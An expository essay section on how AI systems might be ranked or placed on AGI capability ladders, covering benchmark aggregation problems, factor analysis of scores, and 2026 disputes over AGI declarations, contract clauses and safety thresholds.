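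### When the choice of tasks doesn't matter

Suppose a third system, C, matches B on four families and reaches the 80th percentile on planning. C reaches every threshold that B reaches, so it ranks at least as high as B under all three pass rules, any weighted average, and any other rule in which doing better on a task never lowers the overall grade. Decision theorists say that C dominates B.

Dominance also holds when the reference group changes. If C does better than B on a planning test, C outperforms at least as many people as B does, whether those people are project managers or members of the general public.

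Real systems sometimes meet this condition. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 above GPT-4 in seven of the ten areas and level with it in the other three, so no set of weights for those areas could put GPT-4 ahead. A critic could still dispute the order by finding a narrower task at which GPT-4 was better.

Dominance can order two systems, but it doesn't determine which rung either is on. C and B, for example, are both Competent under every pass rule. Dominance also can't rank A and B, because each is better than the other at something.

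### Tasks as voters

When each system beats the other on some tasks, ranking them resembles an election. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats the models as candidates and the tasks as voters, each with its own ranking.

Majority voting can then go round in a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from the formal logic questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. Their voters are three ways of judging a model:

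| Judged by | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two votes to one, so there is no winner.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules can't escape trouble either. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem covers any rule that turns several tasks' rankings of three or more models into one coherent ranking. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

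- If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single task always decides the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, so a third model can't affect it.
- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.

The first condition is a form of dominance, and few people would give it up. Benchmarks that combine rankings usually break the third. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models compete on nine tasks, and the benchmark ranks them by how often they beat each other. The first two tie with ten wins each. A fourth model then joins, without changing how any task ranks the original three. The first model beats the newcomer on six tasks and the second beats it on all nine, so the second now leads by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17 for the first model, but its rankings give 16, and the order is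 the same.)

Gordienko and colleagues saw the same thing in real results. Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 on world history questions, but fell below it when they added Llama 2 to the comparison. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the models' rankings. A percentile ladder also uses each system's place among people, so adding another AI system can't change the rung of A or B. But a different reference group could have the same effect as the fourth model and reverse the order of A and B, even if both systems gave the same answers as before.

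The fourth condition is the easiest to relax, since real rankings are far from arbitrary. Gordienko and colleagues checked 198,702 combinations of models, measures and subjects, and majority voting gave a coherent ranking in about 94% of them, compared with 67% for random rankings. It always did so with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Cycles are therefore a problem mainly when the rankings being combined measure different things. An AGI ladder is supposed to cover different abilities, so its developers can't avoid the problem by choosing tasks that rank models similarly.

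Zhang and Hardt measured this trade-off in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. Their diversity score runs from 0, if every task ranks the models identically, to 1, if the rankings look random. To measure stability in the averaging benchmarks, they simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This keeps the models in the same order on that task but shrinks the gaps between their scores, so the task counts for less in the average. They then searched for the mixture of changes that disturbed the overall ranking most. In the other eleven benchmarks, they added weaker models and checked whether the order of the top fifth changed.

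The more diverse benchmarks were less stable. Among benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96. Among those that combine rankings, it was 0.61, possibly because Zhang and Hardt had to estimate missing scores. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tests, had a diversity of 0.13, and 12% of its model pairs changed order. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs changed order.

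These are worst cases, in which a task could lose almost all its influence. When each task had to keep at least half of its original answers, the figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%, so about one pair in eight could still change order. This lower figure is probably a better guide to the effect of an honest disagreement about weights.

### One factor behind many scores

A and B are invented, and real models may rarely differ in this way. If a model that is better at one task is usually better at the others, the weighting will seldom change the models' ranking. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for this pattern in people. The method tries to explain differences in many test scores by a few hidden quantities called factors. AI researchers now apply it to models' benchmark scores.

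Early studies disagreed about how many factors there were. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a 2023 study of 29 language models in which Ryan Burnell and three co-authors found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modeling. Comprehension, the largest, explained 33% of the variance that the tests shared. Variance measures how much the models' scores differed. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one dominant factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, which explained about 66% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites 2024 work by Ruan and co-authors, who used a few components computed from benchmark scores to predict models' other results, including their performance as agents.

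Later studies have mostly found one large factor. The research group Epoch AI reported one in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and so did Sha and Zhao in *BenchScope* (2026). Two other analyses are *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the largest factor |
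|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 76% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations with complete scores | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different models, tests and methods. The number of factors also depends on the statistical rule used to decide which to keep. Zhu mentions a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, which kept eight factors.

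Part of the common factor reflects the models' release dates. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which makes benchmarks agree more than they would for models of the same age. Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that the release date predicted. The largest factor's share of the variance common to all the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, but one factor was still dominant.

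The factor also helps predict performance on work-like tasks. Zhu used each model's average score on eleven benchmarks to predict its score on a twelfth, which was one of four that imitate professional or agentic work. The average explained 77% of the differences between models, and using three factors instead raised that to 81%. A buyer who knows only a model's average score can therefore guess fairly well how it will do on such a benchmark, though not necessarily in the job itself.

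Even with a dominant factor, the top-ranked model can depend on the choice of weights and benchmarks. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks on a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The top model changed in 38% of the draws, and in 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st in mathematics. Two of the benchmarks ranked the models almost identically, so the leaderboard in effect counted one ability twice, much like splitting mathematics into three families. Removing one of the two barely changed the overall order but dropped the leader to fourth. Sha and Zhao concluded that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights.

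Rungs are coarser than rankings, so several contenders for first place may share a rung. Rungs should therefore depend less on the choice of tasks than the 38% suggests, except for systems close to a threshold.

The weighting may matter more among the best models, which are the ones that might reach the upper rungs. Sha and Zhao calculated how many independent dimensions the six benchmarks effectively measured at different levels of ability. The number fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suspect that leading developers had started training for different strengths. Krakauer found a similar change over time on four benchmarks, where the largest factor's share fell from 92% to 64% when models trained for long reasoning arrived. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer calls such results provisional.

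Epoch AI's second, much smaller factor also seems to reflect what a developer chose to work on. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. According to the article, the large general factor could exist because one underlying ability improves performance on every task (a "deep" world), or because developers improve many separate abilities since customers want them all (a "contingent" world).

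Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, and Epoch AI considers Claude's profile weak evidence for the contingent one. In a deep world, someone relying on a general rung could treat a high one as good evidence about untested tasks. In a contingent world, a model could excel at everything its developer had worked on and still fail at reading wiring plans.

### Uneven next to people

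A system's rung would still depend on the task list even if there were a perfect common factor. Suppose a developer releases ten models, each better than the last on all five families, and the tenth is system A. One factor could explain nearly all the differences between the models, and their order would be the same whichever families were counted. But A would still be at the 99th percentile in mathematics and the 30th in reading diagrams, so it could be rated Expert or below Competent depending on the tasks chosen.

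Factor analysis can't detect this, because it describes how models differ from one another, while a rung describes how a model compares with people. Before looking for factors, Zhu and Krakauer both rescale every benchmark so that the average model scores zero. This removes the information needed to assign a rung, such as whether the average model is far above the median person in mathematics and far below in reading diagrams.

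People's scores on different tests are less closely correlated than models' scores. Krakauer puts the largest component in human tests at 40% to 60% of the variance, less than most studies find for models. He points out that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones and optimize for known benchmarks, and both practices make scores rise together. The closer correlation therefore doesn't mean that models have more balanced abilities than people.

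Researchers call a model's capability jagged when the model is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. In early 2026, Todd judged that AI could match experts on coding tasks lasting several hours but was worse than almost all people at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Developers have released much stronger models since, so that gap may have narrowed. If such a system is placed on a single rung, the choice of rung depends on how many of the tasks counted are like managing the contractor.

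The rung also doesn't show which skills a system acquired first. Morris and colleagues warn that a system with strong chemical engineering knowledge but weak ethical reasoning could be dangerous. That system could be on the same rung as one with strong ethical reasoning but weak chemical engineering knowledge.

### A threshold for every family

Some proposals try to deal with uneven systems by setting a numerical threshold for every task family. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) places a system at a level only if its worst result in each family passes that level's threshold. The placement must also stay the same when the tests change slightly.

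This rule has the advantage of needing no weights, and splitting mathematics into three equally easy parts can't raise a system's level. A system that dominates another never gets a lower level. But the list of families matters, because each new one gives a system another chance to fail. If the threshold were the 50th percentile for every family, A would be below Competent because of its diagram score, and would become an Expert if the testers removed diagrams and planning from the list.

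Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, also combines ten scores, for abilities such as planning, memory and tool use, into one index. It is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them and so penalizes a lopsided system. With equal weights, and using the percentiles of A and B as their scores:

A = (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.30)^(1/5) ≈ 0.6996

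B = (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70)^(1/5) = 0.7000

A leads by 6.6 points in the ordinary average but trails very slightly in the index, and a little more weight on mathematics would put A back in front. A zero in any one ability would make the whole index zero, regardless of the other scores.

A threshold is justified if there is evidence that systems above it can do something useful that systems below it can't. Chojecki doesn't provide that evidence. He lets testers set the threshold for each family either relative to other systems or as a fixed target, and his experiments use synthetic data. The levels of performance that earn zero and full marks for each ability are also a matter of choice. He suggests a well-tuned AI agent for zero and a team of experts for full marks.

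Chojecki also argues that testers don't need to run every possible test, because a well-spread sample can show how a system would do on the tests in between. His proof depends on the assumption that similar tests produce similar scores, which is least likely to hold for jagged systems.

Engineers justify a threshold by working back from the intended use, as they do with a star tracker's pointing error. The electrical contractor could test several AI systems on old wiring plans with known faults and find the diagram-reading score above which they miss few enough faults. A museum that wanted map captions would probably need a different score. Chojecki allows the weights of the families to be "application-specific", and the thresholds would have to be too.

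## What has happened when someone had to say that a rung was reached?

The electrical contractor can set a pass mark for reading wiring plans and check an AI system against it. AI companies have had less clear criteria for deciding whether a system had reached AGI or some other named level. In September 2026, two company leaders announced AGI without giving a criterion. OpenAI and Microsoft had made parts of a contract depend on AGI, and spent years changing how they would recognize it before dropping the idea. Anthropic had a written threshold for one effect of AI, faster AI research, but people could still dispute whether the company had crossed it.

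### GPT-6 Astra and "the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said he expected "most people's AGI threshold" to be met by the previous model, Astra or the next one.

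Brockman's statement is hard to refute because he also allowed for the next model and left the threshold to other people. Finding a simple task that Astra can't do therefore doesn't show that he is wrong.

A reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), he answered that the term was no longer relevant to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept, connected with the company's mission. Huxiu found two other answers from OpenAI's leaders within ten days of his. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that the company wasn't quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that OpenAI had come 80% of the way. Measuring progress as a percentage requires a defined end point and equal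 units, and the charter's definition of AGI doesn't provide them.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on September 6 that AGI had arrived. It was his third such declaration, according to Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In March he was responding to a specific criterion from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang said "I think we've achieved AGI" and then pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. His September post didn't mention the billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, a financial analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this would remain hypothetical until somebody saw it happen.

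Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang does have one, though that doesn't make him wrong. But if a speaker gives no criterion, listeners can only judge the claim by how much they trust the speaker.

AGI Society also found no definition, test or threshold in either man's statement. It compared Astra's record with tests researchers had proposed since 1950. For two of the older tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test of originality, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra's newer results included 97.6% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages don't share a scale, so averaging them would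 not produce a grade.

The figures also kept changing for a while after OpenAI published them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered metrics. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.

It was also easy to credit Astra with another system's work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed an AI-written proof concerning the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. AGI Society treats the proof as evidence of what OpenAI is developing, but not of what Astra can do alone. NASA would also rate the two models separately, since an improved fuel cell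 doesn't share a rating with the old one.

The required success rate also makes a large difference. Huxiu reports that Astra could work independently for about 12 hours if it had to succeed half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. Anyone calling Astra an independent worker would have to say which success rate the job requires.

### Two scores on the same games

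Brockman drew attention to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test conditions for the two scores differed in what the model could carry from one turn to the next.

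| | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter set-up |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can carry forward | Notes that it chooses to keep | Its hidden reasoning as well, with long conversations compressed |
| What the score is for | Comparing companies' models under equal conditions | Finding out how a model does with its developer's own memory features |
| Astra's best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | About $26,000 | About $19,000 |

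The two best scores used different settings for how long the model reasons. With both set-ups at the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6%, so most of the gap comes from the memory features.

The score that matters depends on the question. A customer gets Astra with OpenAI's memory features, so the higher score is a better guide to the product. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, and Astra fell well short of that requirement. Hendrycks and colleagues differed from Burnell and colleagues in much the same way over whether a model's built-in tools should count.

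The comparison with people was more favorable. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline was the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes people who gave up on a level, so it is probably a little harder to beat than the median of everyone who tried. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI at this, but its report says plainly that Astra had matched and surpassed them.

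ARC Prize nevertheless did not claim that Astra was AGI. When it launched the test, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals. The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh made a similar point in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He said that the test covers one part of intelligence, and he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh was in effect proposing Morris and colleagues' rule for refusing a rung, which requires only examples of ordinary failures.

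By November 17, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. If a ladder had defined AGI as passing this test, three companies would have reached AGI within three months. The test's designers were already discussing what to measure next.

### Eight tasks out of ten

Marcus had his own criterion, which he had agreed on with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was far more optimistic about AI than he was. On December 30, 2024, they published a bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage would give $20,000 to charity if it couldn't, and Marcus would give $2,000 if it could. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

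| Ability the task calls for | Tasks |
|---|---|
| An ordinary adult's | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; master a new video game within hours |
| An expert's | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| That of the most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

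Marcus and Brundage came much closer to an acceptance test, a test agreed beforehand that settles whether a rung has been reached. They fixed the tasks, the pass mark and the deadline. They suggested a budget of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, and ruled out using ten completely separate systems. A panel that both of them accept will decide.

The panel still has a lot to decide, including what makes a screenplay "Oscar-caliber" and how general the successful systems are. Marcus and Brundage softened and clarified the mathematical task after a mathematician raised concerns. It originally covered arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, but the proofs may now rely only on results that are already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics or that testers can trace back to those libraries with a little extra reading. The AI has to convert 20 out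 of 20 such proofs, from different areas of mathematics.

The pass mark of eight is also higher than it looks. Roytburg presents the ten tasks as things that a well-educated adult can do, but only four fit that description. A system that could do every task that ordinary adults and experts can do would score six and fail. To pass, it would also have to succeed at two or more of the tasks that call for the most proficient people. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which is fair if AGI means what Legg and Goertzel meant by it.

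Marcus wrote after Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks (comment reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the mathematical task, but that task calls for twenty proofs. The bet runs for another year.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) traces the later wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Huxiu describes the clause as a safeguard for OpenAI's mission, because something as important as AGI shouldn't belong to one company.

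The only public definition was in OpenAI's charter, which doesn't specify how to count "economically valuable work" or how many people a system must outperform. In 2019 these gaps probably mattered little to either company, because no system came close.

The companies later defined AGI by a profit figure, according to a December 2024 report in The Information, which Willison quotes. Under an agreement made the year before, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given investors. The companies had not published the terms, so the figure rests on The Information's account of those documents.

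A profit figure is easier to check than a claim that a system outperforms humans. But the reported wording was about systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone might have had to forecast them before the money came in. Profit also depends on much besides intelligence. A chatbot could earn a lot from advertising without becoming more intelligent, and a far better system might earn little if rivals offered something similar. Basil Halperin, an economist who spoke to Roytburg, thinks competition could leave OpenAI and Anthropic "kind of like Uber and Lyft", with less profit than Google or Apple.

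In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms under which it would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give them a criterion to apply. In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. They replaced the arrangement two months later (Microsoft, 2026).

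| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Selling access to OpenAI's models through other clouds | Largely restricted to Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Allowed on any cloud |

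The companies now describe the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* describes the phrase as an apparent reference to the clause. Brockman's answer at the Astra briefing supports both readings.

The change affects how much weight his "AGI era" deserves. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI under the October 2025 terms, the panel would have had to examine the claim, and confirming it would have ended payments worth 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft would have had good reason to contest it. By September 2026, a declaration changed nothing between the two companies. Huxiu's writer rightly declines to infer a motive from this order of events, since companies revise contracts for many commercial reasons. But a claim with no contractual consequences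 is weaker evidence than one that a partner with billions at stake has had the chance to challenge.

Microsoft could have acted as a customer who refuses a product that misses its specification, but it would have needed a specification to hold OpenAI to. Although the two companies had lawyers, money and several years to write one, they ended up with calendar dates instead, such as the end of 2030, which can be checked without an expert panel.

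### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, because systems that help build their successors could make dangerous abilities arrive sooner than people can prepare for them. The threshold applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

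METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its model. METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed, and because its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

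Five days before Anthropic's filing, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

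Anthropic and METR were at least discussing the same quantity, a rate of progress compared with an earlier rate, so METR could say that Anthropic's figure was too low, a criticism nobody could make of Huang's post.

Even so, the estimate is still disputable. It covers well-specified tasks, such as fixing a program to pass a given test, and progress on vaguer work could be slower. A different starting period would give a different multiple. The cause is also hard to isolate. Suppose a laboratory's models gained 10 points on some test last year and 20 this year, but the laboratory also doubled its computing budget. AI assistance might explain all of the extra 10 points or none of them. Outsiders can't check how METR dealt with this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up too.

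The words "or expects" make the largest difference. Two people could accept every figure in METR's assessment and still disagree about what will happen next year. NASA would never rate a spacecraft TRL 9 just because its engineers expected the mission to succeed.

A safety threshold, however, has a different purpose from TRL 9. Buyers use TRL 9 as evidence that a technology has already worked, so it has to rest on results. Anthropic's threshold is supposed to make the company take precautions in time, and waiting for proof of a dramatic speed-up would delay them too long. A forecast is acceptable evidence for this purpose, provided that declaring the threshold reached too early does much less harm than declaring it too late. The weak point is that the company both makes the forecast and decides what follows from it.

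### Levels defined one step ahead

Anthropic had earlier tried to build a safety ladder without describing its top. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, loosely based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined because such systems were too far off, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3.

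The idea is attractive for a technology whose end point nobody knows. The company only has to describe dangers one step away, which it can do in some detail, and it can learn from each level before defining the next. But it has to write the next definition while developing the models the definition will apply to, so it will be tempted to write one that suits those models.

In October 2024 Anthropic revised the policy to set separate capability thresholds for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or automated AI research, instead of sorting whole models into levels. It tied each threshold to required safeguards, and the levels now referred mainly to those safeguards. This made the policy more like a list of specific tasks that a model must not be able to do unless safeguards are in place.

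The new thresholds were still hard to apply. In May 2025 Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, saying that it could no longer rule this out. Eighteen months later, with the research threshold, it again acted before it could show that a model had reached the rung. That was probably the right decision both times, but it means that readers can't infer from the ASL-3 safeguards what Claude Opus 4 could do.

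### Does ambiguity mean that AGI is near?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that AGI was a useful idea when AI was far from it but is misleading now. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the best AI systems could only filter spam or read zip codes, every definition lay in roughly the same direction, so people who used the word could be understood. Today's systems are inside the cloud, meeting some definitions and falling well short of others, so two people who use the word may mean entirely different things.

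She had once thought the differences between the definitions might not matter in practice. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, it might have met them all at about the same time. Because its capabilities are uneven, years could pass between meeting the first definition and meeting the last.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replies that the growing ambiguity is a sign that AGI is near, and that the term still helps. He has a point: nobody argued about whether a spam filter was AGI, so an argument about whether Astra is shows that AI has advanced a lot. This also follows from Toner's picture, since AI could only have entered the cloud by improving.

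The reaction to Astra gives Irving some support, because experts who rejected Brockman's claim had to explain what Astra lacked. But ambiguity is poor evidence of how near AGI is. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said in 2023 that AGI had arrived, and Toner lists further claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026. Ambiguity that has lasted more than three years could last several more. It can also grow for reasons unrelated to capability, such as companies finding the word useful in advertising. Altman recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

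The Microsoft contract fits Toner's argument better. In 2019, when the boundary was distant, "AGI" was good enough to mark it. As OpenAI's systems improved, the companies reportedly tried a profit figure, then a panel, and finally dropped the term. Irving could answer that their search for a firmer test was another sign that AGI was near. It may have been, but that would not have helped a panel decide whether OpenAI still owed Microsoft money.

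Irving's point has more practical value in Anthropic's case. When the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, it added safeguards because of that uncertainty. A government could likewise start preparing for AGI once serious people disagree about whether it has arrived. This only works for decisions where acting too early has few drawbacks. Toner is right about decisions that need a definite yes or no, such as declaring that a system has reached a rung.

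### Concrete milestones

Toner proposes that people who expect AI to change the world at some point should say which development would bring the change about, and why. Her examples are:

- AI that fully automates AI research, which could lead to an explosive increase in its intelligence
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
- AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else
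- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration

These are more specific than AGI, but some are easier to check than others. An observer could look for human researchers who still do necessary work at an AI company. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so replacing "AGI" with "conscious AI" would make a declaration harder to settle.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, has worked out the third example in more detail. Her milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and robots that could keep the power on, mine materials, make new chips and go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks this will more likely than not exist within ten years, and she expects many people who say we already have AGI to find that prediction crazy. People can miss this disagreement when they talk only about "AGI".

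Cotra's milestone also depends on what people have built and put to use. An AI system that could run a power station doesn't count towards self-sufficiency while people still build and maintain all the power stations, because it might struggle to replace those people in time. Cotra sees this as an advantage. In this respect, her milestone is closer to TRL 9 than to the AGI ladder of Morris and colleagues, which grades potential regardless of deployment.

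Nobody can run the test, because it would begin with everyone on Earth dying. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few tasks and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace. Observers could still track progress toward the rung by counting how many steps in making and powering chips need people.

A milestone can sound concrete before anyone has defined it. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, want to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but The Decoder reports that they will "define what that means" when the time comes. OpenAI will therefore set the standard when it already knows what its system can do.

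Halperin proposes looking at financial markets instead. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Growth of 10% a year would mean real rates near 10%. He told Roytburg that real rates had risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, and that Astra had added little. He also cited a study by two MIT economists that found long-term US Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases.

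Anyone can look up an interest rate, and no AI company sets it. But it reflects what investors expect of the economy, and they could be wrong about AI or worried about something else. Toner notes that some people who have thought hard about the question expect huge changes that might not show up in economic statistics. She prefers physical signs, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year.

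Toner suggests the word "superintelligence" for people who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go. She admits that the term is also vague, but thinks it is far enough from today's AI to indicate a useful direction, as "AGI" did twenty years ago. Her argument implies that the term will stop being useful when AI gets close to superintelligence, so anyone who may have to declare that it has been reached will need a more specific target before then.

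## Can superintelligence be graded above the human range?

Toner thinks "superintelligence" is still far enough away to be a useful word, but Morris and colleagues have already given it a criterion. A general system at level 5, the top of their ladder, "outperforms 100% of humans". Testers would find it very hard to show that a system had met this criterion, and the ladder has no higher level for a system that did.

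### What beating everyone in a sample proves

Suppose testers pick 1,000 people at random from the world's population, give them the same task as an AI system, and find that the system beats them all. The calculation is the same as for the bookkeeping agent's errors. If a share *p* of all people could beat the system, the chance of picking none of them, (1 − *p*)^1000, falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that no more than about 3 people in 1,000, or 24 million of the world's 8 billion, would beat the system.

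Testing more people lowers the limit only slowly. To bring it down to a million people, the testers would need a sample of about 24,000. If exactly one person alive could beat the system, they would have to test 95% of humanity to have a 95% chance of finding that person. These figures are for a single task, and a general system has to win on most tasks.

Seeking out the best people works better than picking people at random. A chess program that consistently beats the ten highest-rated players is almost certainly better than everyone else too, because thousands of tournaments have already ranked the players. But nobody has ranked people on how well they calm an angry customer or notice that a contract is missing a page. For tasks like these, testers could recruit well-regarded experts, who would be tougher opponents than 1,000 random people, but the testers couldn't calculate how many better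 people they had missed.

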